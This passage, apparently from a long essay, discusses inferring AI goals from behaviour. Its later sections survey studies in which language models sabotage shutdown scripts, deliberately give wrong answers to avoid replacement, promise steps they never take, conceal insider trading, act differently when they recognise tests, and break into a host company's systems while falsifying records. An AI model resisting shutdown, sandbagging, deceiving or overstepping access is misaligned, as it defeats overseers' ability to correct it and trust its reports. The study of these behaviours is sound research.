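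The blocked room passes the test. Both actions now lead back to A, so shaping there changes the rewards for "go" and "stay" by the same amount. With the way open, shaping changes them equally only if Φ(A) = Φ(B), in which case it adds the same constant to every reward. Cao and colleagues find that two environments are typically enough if the agent's actions have varied enough effects. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to two or three experts who share a reward but work in different environments or discount the future differently.

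This supports the view that a goal shows in how a system responds to disturbance. Loeb relied on the same idea when he changed what was at the ends of his tube, and experimenters can use the theorem to work out which changes are worth making. It also explains why watching the CoinRun agent on more of its training levels would not have revealed its goal.

In practice, two environments can satisfy the condition and still be so alike that small errors in estimating how often the agent chooses each action lead to large errors in the inferred reward. More data reduces these errors, but only for differences in reward that affect behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when the reward is built from a fixed list of features, the squared error in the estimated weights is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations.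 Their measure of error excludes differences that do not affect behaviour. Even a million demonstrations from the open room would not help an observer tell whether the agent is eager or reluctant.

Economists often avoid the need for a second environment by fixing the reward of one action in advance, for example by assuming that buying nothing is worth zero. If we assume that "stay" earns zero in our example, only the eager agent's reward fits. But we would reach the same conclusion if the agent were really reluctant, because the conclusion depends on the assumption and not on the behaviour.

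Cao and colleagues also make the strong assumption that the reward for an action stays the same when its consequences change. The eager agent kept choosing "go" in the blocked room because its reward was for going. If its reward had been for arriving in B, it would have had no reason to choose "go" there. While the way was open, "go" always led to B, so no observation from that time could show which of the two was rewarded.

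Suppose instead that the shaping terms depend on the state the agent actually enters. The reluctant agent then earns 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5 for pushing at the blocked door and −0.5 for waiting, so it keeps pushing, just as the eager agent does. Shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor, and Ng, Harada and Russell showed that, apart from rescaling, no other change to a reward does. We can't distinguish two such rewards by blocking doors, but picking the wrong one won't make us mispredict what the agent does at a blocked door. Dennett would probably deny that there is any fact about which of them the agent has. Someone who takes goals to be inner states could say there is such a fact, but would have to find it by other means.

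The observer must also know what the agent knows. If the reluctant agent has not noticed that the way is blocked, it will choose "go" and look eager. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that an estimated reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the researcher left out. A commuter who never takes the ferry may dislike boats or may not know the ferry exists. Inferring a reward is even harder when the agent is still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that an observer can infer such an agent's reward in some settings, but that this cannot be guaranteed in others.

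Inferring an objective from behaviour also assumes that the agent does not act differently when it is watched. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this assumption fails for a language model that can recognise a test. If the reluctant agent knew that the blocked room was an experiment and wanted to seem eager, it could choose "go" there and stay put at the next blocked door.

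### Bad at winning or good at losing

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how competently the agent pursues its reward. Without that knowledge, the observer can't tell whether a father who loses to his daughter at chess every Sunday is trying to win but playing badly, or losing on purpose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines this problem.

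We can model an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function fits every policy, because for any π there is a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So without some assumption about the planner, behaviour rules out no reward function. Observing the agent in more environments helped with shaping, but it does not help here, because the planner can be just as arbitrary in the new ones.

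This may seem a cheap result, since scientists routinely ignore contrived hypotheses in favour of simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity does not help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider three absurd pairs that all fit π:

- a planner that follows π regardless, with a reward of zero everywhere;
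- a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whatever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

Each absurd pair of planner and reward needs only a program for the agent's policy π and a few extra lines. No pair that fits can be much shorter, because we can always compute π by applying the planner to the reward. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as possible. A pair that people would find reasonable also has to describe the agent's biases, which are intricate. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate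 than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the reasonable pair is probably longer than the absurd ones.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that if a planner p and a reward R fit a system's behaviour, then so does the reversed pair (−p, −R), and its description is almost the same length. The planner −p does with any reward what p would have done with the opposite reward. A father who wants to win and plays badly can also be described as wanting to lose and playing well. This is a problem for Dennett's cryptographer's constraint, which holds that more behaviour makes a second reading harder to find. The reversed reading of the woman in the cellar grew longer with everything she did, but reversing p and R adds only two minus signs, however much behaviour the pair has to explain.

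The two descriptions of the father predict the same moves, so someone who already knows his whole policy and only wants to predict his play hardly needs to choose between them. But Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that serve people's preferences. A machine built to help the father would have to either coach him or help him throw the game. They applied an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward that fits his behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

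The weakest step is the claim that the reasonable pair is too complex, because a very complex pair may still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour. Suppose the shortest program that plays the father's moves contains a wish to win and a clumsy procedure for choosing moves. The absurd pairs need that program plus some extra lines, so they are slightly longer than the reasonable pair. A parallel argument in physics would replace the laws of nature with one "law" that lists everything that ever happens, yet physicists do not usually conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws. This reply shows only that Armstrong and Mindermann have not established their conclusion. People may have no separate wish and procedure for a short program to contain, and a preference for short programs still cannot reliably separate a pair from its reversal.

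What we mean by a goal gives a better answer to the reversed pair. If the father can find a losing reply to anything his daughter tries, even her worst blunders, his behaviour is directed at losing, and it would be odd to say that he wants to win but has a planner that reliably picks losing moves. Plasticity and persistence therefore exclude many reversed pairs. They help less when the father mixes good and bad moves, because we must then decide which to count as mistakes.

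Armstrong and Mindermann would say that this answer relies on a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about preferences or rationality that we cannot derive from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational, so people must share some assumptions of this kind. In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Stuart_Armstrong (2020) denies that the result supports general scepticism about preferences. He hopes that a few labelled examples of biases might teach a machine to use everything that people have written about each other. He also describes a pessimistic possibility, in which preferences and biases are so hard to tell apart that the machine goes wrong as soon as it runs out of examples. For instance, an irrelevant number can influence what someone will pay, and formally this bias looks much like a preference.

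One of his readers, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Most of us approve of saving more than we do, and bias may explain this difference. The comparison gives us new evidence, but we still need to assume that people's approval is closer to what they want than their behaviour is.

*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that irrational behaviour can reveal more about people's rewards than rational behaviour would, if we model the irrationality correctly. It also finds that treating people as rational when they are not can be worse than learning nothing from their behaviour. For example, a walker who doesn't plan ahead and turns aside for every bakery tells us more about his tastes than one who plans ahead and walks straight home. But we have to know that he doesn't plan ahead, or we might conclude that he set out to visit every bakery in town.

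### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in conditions where it has not been observed. They assume that the agent pursues its goal competently and that the observer can see how well it is doing, but does not know the agent's world model, which represents how its environment works.

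In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 and tries to help as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but neither the AI nor the observer can tell them apart. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each blood pressure. Somebody proposes using it for patients who take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to 1. The table shows what the AI might believe under two models, M and N.

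| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Treatment that usually works | Treatment that works with the second drug, in model M | Treatment that works with the second drug, in model N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | neither | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | 1 | 0 |

Without the second drug, the models agree about every patient. Treatment 0 cures 40 per cent and treatment 1 cures 60 per cent, so the AI chooses treatment 1. With the second drug, model M implies that treatment 1 cures 80 per cent and treatment 0 only 20 per cent, so an AI with model M would continue with treatment 1. Model N implies that treatment 0 cures 80 per cent and treatment 1 only 40 per cent, so an AI with model N would switch to treatment 0. The models differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1 during the observations, so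 nobody could tell from a record of past treatments which model the AI has.

Sometimes the observer can do better. To rule out treatment 0, say, we should make the comparison as favourable to it as the evidence allows. We assume that every patient whose blood pressure was not 1 would recover with treatment 0 and fail to recover with treatment 1. If treatment 1 still cures more people, a competent AI will not choose treatment 0, whatever its world model. When the AI has no other information about its patients, this gives a simple condition. Write *z* for the blood pressure that the second drug produces. We can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

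P₁(z and recovery) + P₀(z and no recovery) > 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed under each treatment. In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so we cannot rule it out. The corresponding sum for ruling out treatment 1 is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2.

Suppose that 90 patients in every 100 already have a blood pressure of 1. Of these 90, treatment 1 would cure 70 and treatment 0 would fail to cure 50. As shares of all 100 patients, these add up to 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Even if the other 10 would all recover only with treatment 0, treatment 1 would cure 70 of the 100 and treatment 0 would cure 50. So the AI will not choose treatment 0, and we know this before anyone has taken the second drug.

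The condition is hard to meet. If the treatments do not affect blood pressure, the sum can exceed 1 only when more than half the patients already have the blood pressure that the drug produces. So in this simple case, observers cannot rule out either treatment if the new conditions were unusual in the past, however many patient records they have. Bellot and colleagues also prove that their general condition cannot be improved without further assumptions. Whenever it fails, we can construct two world models that fit everything observed and lead to opposite choices.

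If the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change but not what, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Observing the AI in more environments helps. For example, if researchers gave some patients the second drug while the AI was learning, they could see which treatment then worked better, and a competent AI would choose that treatment.

The same reasoning limits what we can learn from an AI's behaviour about whether it regards its decisions as fair. On one definition, a decision is fair to someone if the outcome would have been just as good had that person belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues show that any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing its decisions are perfectly fair in this sense, so observers can never conclude from behaviour alone that it means to be unfair.

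These results depend on three assumptions. The AI must have accurate beliefs about what its actions do in the environments where it learned. It must choose whatever it expects to work best. And the observer must be able to measure what the AI is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues show how to relax each assumption. The observer needs a wider margin before ruling anything out if the AI's beliefs are only roughly accurate, or if it ignores small differences between treatments.

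The assumption about measuring the goal is much harder to relax. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue its own idea of health, which counts as healthy at least 90 per cent of the patients whom the doctors' test shows to be healthy. Bellot and colleagues still obtain a lower limit on how strongly the AI prefers one treatment to the other, but the limit would have to be positive to rule out a treatment. Their formula for this case multiplies two numbers that are at most 1 and then subtracts 1, so the limit never rises above zero. A developer who knows only that an AI's goal is closely correlated with the intended one therefore cannot use this formula to rule out any choice, even with unlimited data.

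## Whether experiments can establish an AI system's motive in advance

An experimenter can use the theorems about inferring objectives to work out which change of environment would distinguish two goals, but must still think of the goals, build the environments and test a real system in them. Researchers have done this with language models that interfere with their own shutdown, and they still disagree about what the results mean.

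The disagreement is about *motive*, the goal that actually leads a system to act, as opposed to other goals that the same act would serve. A model that blocks a shutdown might be trying to stay in operation, to finish its work, or to win a game it believes it is playing. All three motives lead to the same act while the work is unfinished, but they may lead to different acts once the work is done.

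### Models that kept working

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) describe more than 100,000 trials that their organisation, Palisade Research, ran on thirteen language models. Each model worked through simple maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would shut it down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown and continued working on the problems.

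Clear instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance more in some models than in others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 at first resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Even when the instruction put shutdown above everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2 per cent of trials. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user writes to it.

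Thorstad is not surprised that the models resisted shutdown before anyone told them not to. The experimenters had asked them to solve the problems, and given the information the models had, a shutdown would only interrupt this. He adds that most of the resistance that remained after they were told came from one model on one task, in which nobody could have been harmed. The trials show that some models will interfere with a shutdown, but they were less suited to showing why, because a model whose goal was to survive and one whose goal was to finish the problems would both have resisted.

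### Variations meant to separate the motives

In July 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tried to find out why. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the experiment, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose written reasoning they could read. The model had to fetch problems until it received the message "Done", and then submit all its answers together. The third problem came with a notice that the next fetch would shut the model down. If it complied, it could never submit its answers.

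The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model fetched the next problem immediately, so a model that first saved its work or looked around failed. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

| What the team did | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Gave no warning of a shutdown | 7% |
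| Warned that a shutdown notice might come and told the model to comply | 84% |
| Also said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| Also said that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Went back to the original instructions, but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

The warning separates a model that objects to being shut down from one that doesn't know whether anybody wants it to comply. Most of the failures disappeared, so most did not reflect a firm objection. In the other 16 per cent of runs, the model did things such as looking through the files or trying to disable the shutdown script. Each time, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish the task, or at least save its progress.

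This suggested that the model had two instructions and could not determine which took priority. If so, ranking them should remove the remaining failures, whereas it should not change the behaviour of a model with a goal of survival. With the instructions ranked, there were no failures in 1,000 runs, so we can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate in that exact set-up is below 0.3 per cent.

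But the new message also told the model to keep fetching problems, because the team had noticed that it sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing, which counted as a failure. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore have come from this instruction on how to comply. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a report on several investigations of this kind, calls careful changes to the prompt by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis about a model's behaviour, but warns that it is hard to know what a given change alters.

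Telling the model that it would be wiped and replaced did not change its instructions but increased what it stood to lose. A model that cared about its own survival should resist more in this case. The model still complied every time, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team added the threat only to a version in which the model already complied every time. The result shows that the threat could not override an explicit order of priority, but a milder concern for survival would not have shown up. Adding the threat to the version with 84 per cent compliance would have been more informative, because a fall to 70 per cent, say, would have shown that the model gave its own survival some weight. Palisade had a result of roughly this kind. *SURVIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling models they would never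 run again modestly increased sabotage among those that already resisted.

Moving the shutdown to the end is the most revealing variation, because it removes the unfinished task without adding an instruction that might override the model's other aims. Once it has submitted its answers, a model that wants to finish its work has no reason to resist, while a model that wants to exist for its own sake has as much reason as before. All three models complied with the shutdown every time. Loeb's test with the leaves used the same method.

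The model may also have thought it was solving a puzzle. The team used an AI judge to look for signs of this in the model's reasoning. In 33 per cent of its failures without a warning, the model wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. With the warning, there were far fewer failures, but the model wondered this in 89 per cent of them. In the discussion under the post, one of the investigators compared the model to someone in an escape room who is about to take a key when a voice announces that taking it will end the game. Many players would assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle. If the model was reasoning like this, its behaviour is evidence of how it approaches puzzles, but not much evidence of how it would respond to a real shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues distrust staged scenarios for much the same reason.

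Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did, but that this environment had too many other influences to be good evidence either way. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (March 2026) makes the general point that investigations in such environments often find these influences instead of the model's motives.

### A rival to self-preservation, or a source of it

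One reader of the post thought the team had refuted an unnecessary assumption. The usual argument for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain means, such as staying in operation, help with almost any end. It does not assume that the systems value their existence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in 2012, and in 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the result, if shutdown cuts off every other outcome, most reward functions favour avoiding it. On this view, a model that blocks a shutdown so that it can finish its maths problems is an example of the behaviour people worry about, because its self-preservation comes from its goal of finishing the task.

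One investigator answered by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown only as long as it sees that shutdown would prevent it from completing a particular task. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The investigator thought the narrow kind explained everything in the experiment, so the results gave no reason to believe in the general kind, though it might also exist.

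The critic replied that the distinction matters less than it seems. Suppose a model has no lasting goal but works out in each conversation that a shutdown would obstruct its task. It would then resist every time, just as if it had a survival drive. The investigator still thought the difference was important. If a model's goals come from its instructions, people can limit those goals in the same instructions, but instructions may not change a goal that the model carries from one conversation to the next.

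The critic doubted that such limits would work unless people named each unwanted behaviour. The critic predicted that telling the model its real goal was to obey the user's intent would not have stopped it from avoiding shutdown. The investigator agreed, but on the grounds that the situation was too odd for the model to tell what the user intended. Nobody in the exchange reported having tried this instruction.

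Much of this disagreement is about what counts as self-preservation. If the term covers anything a system does to stay in operation, then wanting to finish a task is one possible cause of it. If it means valuing one's existence for its own sake, then wanting to finish a task is a rival explanation, and the experiment in which shutdown came after the task was done supports that explanation. The critic could still accept the experiment's result, because a model that valued staying in operation only as a means would also comply once it had nothing left to do.

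But if instrumental convergence means that almost every goal gives a system some reason to avoid shutdown, we learn almost nothing about its goal from seeing it avoid shutdown. For the same reason, Mr Smith's refusal of a lift was weak evidence of his motive. We learn more when a model lets itself be shut down, because fewer goals are compatible with that.

Thorstad separately objects to the step from "staying on would help with this goal" to "the system will try to stay on". A system may have several goals, and one of them may be to do what people ask. Showing that staying on would help with one goal doesn't show that it would serve all of them together. A model with the goals of solving its maths problems and following its instructions could behave exactly as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

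### Does an instruction remove a motive or outweigh it?

The critic offered another reading of the results. Perhaps the model sees that avoiding shutdown would help it but does not consider this a good enough reason to disobey an explicit instruction. The instruction would then outweigh the motive without removing it.

Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who picks something up on a walk and drops it when asked. Dropping it doesn't show that the dog never wanted it. He wants to eat it if nobody objects, and he wants to obey if somebody does. We can infer from his obedience which want is stronger, but to learn about the weaker one we have to see what he does when nobody is calling him. The equivalent in the shutdown experiment is the version without a warning, in which the model complied at once only 7 per cent of the time. But we cannot tell from that version whether the model was protecting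 itself or its answers.

An experimenter could distinguish an absent motive from an outweighed one by varying both the threat to the model and the strength of the instruction to comply. Threatening to delete a model that gives no weight to its survival should make no difference, however weak the instruction. If the model gives survival some weight, the threat should change what it does once the instruction is weak enough. Perfect compliance with one very strong instruction fits both hypotheses. Google DeepMind's team accept that their results leave room for a mild preference for survival, and that resistance might return in a different environment. The two hypotheses also lead us to expect different behaviour in situations where nobody has thought to give the instruction.

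Goals that come from training are even harder to test. Another reader suggested replacing the maths task with a drive that researchers had trained into the model, and an investigator agreed that this would probably produce stronger resistance. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of ordinary software work into shutdown tests, covers only goals given in the model's instructions, and acknowledges that its results may not carry over to misaligned goals acquired in training. It also tests only whether an agent complies with a shutdown request, so an agent that had talked its operator out of ever making one would get a perfect score.

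### What a model's written reasoning adds

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning might reveal their motives. In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues published evidence about how far it does. They built 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about itself. In one, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to report its own faulty dose checks, and the report will get it switched off. They define self-preservation entirely by behaviour, as preventing, delaying or reversing one's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. An AI judge rated each episode, and fixed rules checked the agent's actions to determine whether the person had got what they needed. Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, the judge found self-preservation 26.4 per cent of the time, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini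 3.1 Pro.

The study defined the behaviour without reference to motive, then tested what caused it by changing one pressure at a time in twelve scenarios. When the agent faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, the episodes in which it resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of the total, while those in which it resisted and cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. When the agent learned that the work would get done without it, the episodes citing the task fell to about 6 per cent and those citing its own fate did not change. Either result alone would be only suggestive, but together they are good evidence of at least two motives, because each change reduced one kind of resistance without affecting the other. Outcome devaluation experiments use a similar method to distinguish a rat's desires from its habits.

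They also compared pairs of scenarios that differed in who would bear the consequences. Agents taking a short knowledge test deliberately gave wrong answers in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5 per cent when the score had no consequences. An unfinished maths problem does not explain this difference. But an agent might want to survive only so that it can keep doing its job, so the comparison does not show that any model values its existence for its own sake.

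Other pairs showed that agents often resist on someone else's behalf. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool as when it would remove the agents themselves. A developer who counted only how often agents resisted would not have distinguished the case of the clinic's notes from that of the faked test scores.

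For three of the models, Zhang and colleagues also had the written reasoning. They gave it to another model, GPT-6 Luna, which did not see the scenario or what the agent had done, and the judge that rated the behaviour did not see the reasoning. The judge found self-preservation in 59 to 73 per cent of episodes, depending on the model, when the agent had mentioned its own survival and not dismissed it as a reason, and in 14 to 20 per cent when the agent had dismissed it. Since neither could copy the other's judgement, the reasoning must contain information about the behaviour.

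These figures do not show how well anyone could have predicted an act from what the agent wrote beforehand, because GPT-6 Luna read the reasoning for whole episodes. A mention of survival is weak evidence of self-preservation, since Kimi K3 mentioned its own survival in 97 per cent of its episodes but showed self-preservation in only 29 per cent. In 43 of the 67 episodes in which Kimi K3 did show self-preservation, GPT-6 Luna interpreted the reasoning as a decision to comply. The reasoning and the act might also both come from something else in the model, in which case the reasoning would be a sign of the motive but would not help cause the act.

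Agents' statements to people are less reliable than their written reasoning. In 35 episodes of self-preservation, gpt-oss-120b had reasoned mainly about its own survival, but it told the person so in only 17. Across all the models, what agents told people matched what they did in only 43 per cent of self-preservation episodes. In another 35 per cent, the agent promised to take the requested step but never did. Zhang and colleagues say that they cannot establish an agent's actual motives from the reasons it gives. They put more weight on how behaviour changed between scenarios, which seems right.

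Reasons that a model gives afterwards can be even weaker evidence of its motives. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a guessing game in which the experimenter showed two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state every time and could not have chosen different numbers in different runs. Yet when the experimenter later asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten, and its explanation matched whichever number it had given. When the experimenter had written a secret choice into the text beforehand, the models reported it almost every time.

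In this case there was no choice until somebody asked about it, so the most radical reading of the retrospective objection is literally true. Models may still have reasons before they act. Reasoning that a model writes before acting becomes part of the text it works from, so it can influence the act, which a later explanation cannot do. But an investigator who asks a model after an incident why it did something may get a reason that the model composed only in response to the question.

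### Whether the objective is the model's own

Shkolnikov argues that even if an experiment showed that a model withheld the truth to mislead somebody, we would still not know whether the aim belonged to the model. In September 2026 he tested this with a scenario from earlier research, in which a model plays Alpha, an automated trading system that has bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. Alpha's manager asks whether Alpha had received non-public information. Shkolnikov measured how likely each model was to give each answer before it gave one, because a model's output is partly random and is sometimes the less likely answer.

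One comparison varied whether Amy already knew about the tip. If she knew, a denial could not mislead her. Gemma 4 favoured concealment by 33 percentage points more when she did not know, and Qwen 3.6 by 13 points more. This is much better evidence of deception than a false answer alone, since a confused model should have been equally confused in both cases. But when the questions were phrased negatively, the effect shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen.

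Shkolnikov then asked where the strategy came from. Some prompts described only Alpha's role. Others added the objective of keeping the profits and said that an honest report would forfeit them. A third set also supplied the tactic of describing the trade as the result of public analysis. Supplying the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, which suggests that the objective alone was not enough for the models to arrive at the tactic themselves.

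This does not show that models cannot devise such tactics. If a model concealed something without any stated objective, that would not show it had its own reasons to do so either, because it could have learned the pattern from its training text. Shkolnikov concludes that none of the designs he tested can show that a deceptive objective is the model's own. He argues more generally that training and the prompt determine how a model responds, apart from some randomness that supplies no objective, so we can explain whatever the model does by objectives that came from outside it.

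The argument is sound as a warning about role play, since a model told to play a ruthless trader may stop being ruthless when the role ends. But it is too strict as a general standard. People's wants also have causes, and we don't usually deny that a man wants a newspaper just because his upbringing taught him to read one. On the historical view, artificial agents get their goals through training, so tracing an objective to training would be no reason to say that the model lacks it.

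A developer needs to know whether an objective will persist when conditions change. An objective that exists only in a prompt disappears when somebody changes the prompt, but one from training may appear in situations that nobody has tested. Shkolnikov himself says that the dangerous kind would survive changes in prompting and test conditions, and experimenters can look for that. He grants that if a model stops pursuing a task once they remove the software that keeps prompting it, the objective came from outside. But he denies that continuing would show the objective was the model's own, because a model with no objective also keeps producing text until something stops it. This is a fair point about a model that merely continues, but it is much less convincing about one that keeps reaching the same outcome by new routes, in different roles and despite obstacles, which is the kind of evidence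 that Braithwaite and Nagel looked for.

### A motive revised after the event

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) initially said that the agents were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* also described their goal as stealing the solutions. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. METR, an independent evaluator, had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The AI systems found an interest in the scoring in 97 agents and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. They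 classified the scoring as the main motive for about 60 per cent and the solutions or records for about 30 per cent, but METR thought the two were often hard to tell apart and did not check the classifications in detail. The records had gaps, agents had falsified small parts of them, and the AI analysts made mistakes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still called looking up solutions a primary driver. Some of the best evidence for METR's view also comes from this report, which states that most of the agents already had the correct answer and kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it.
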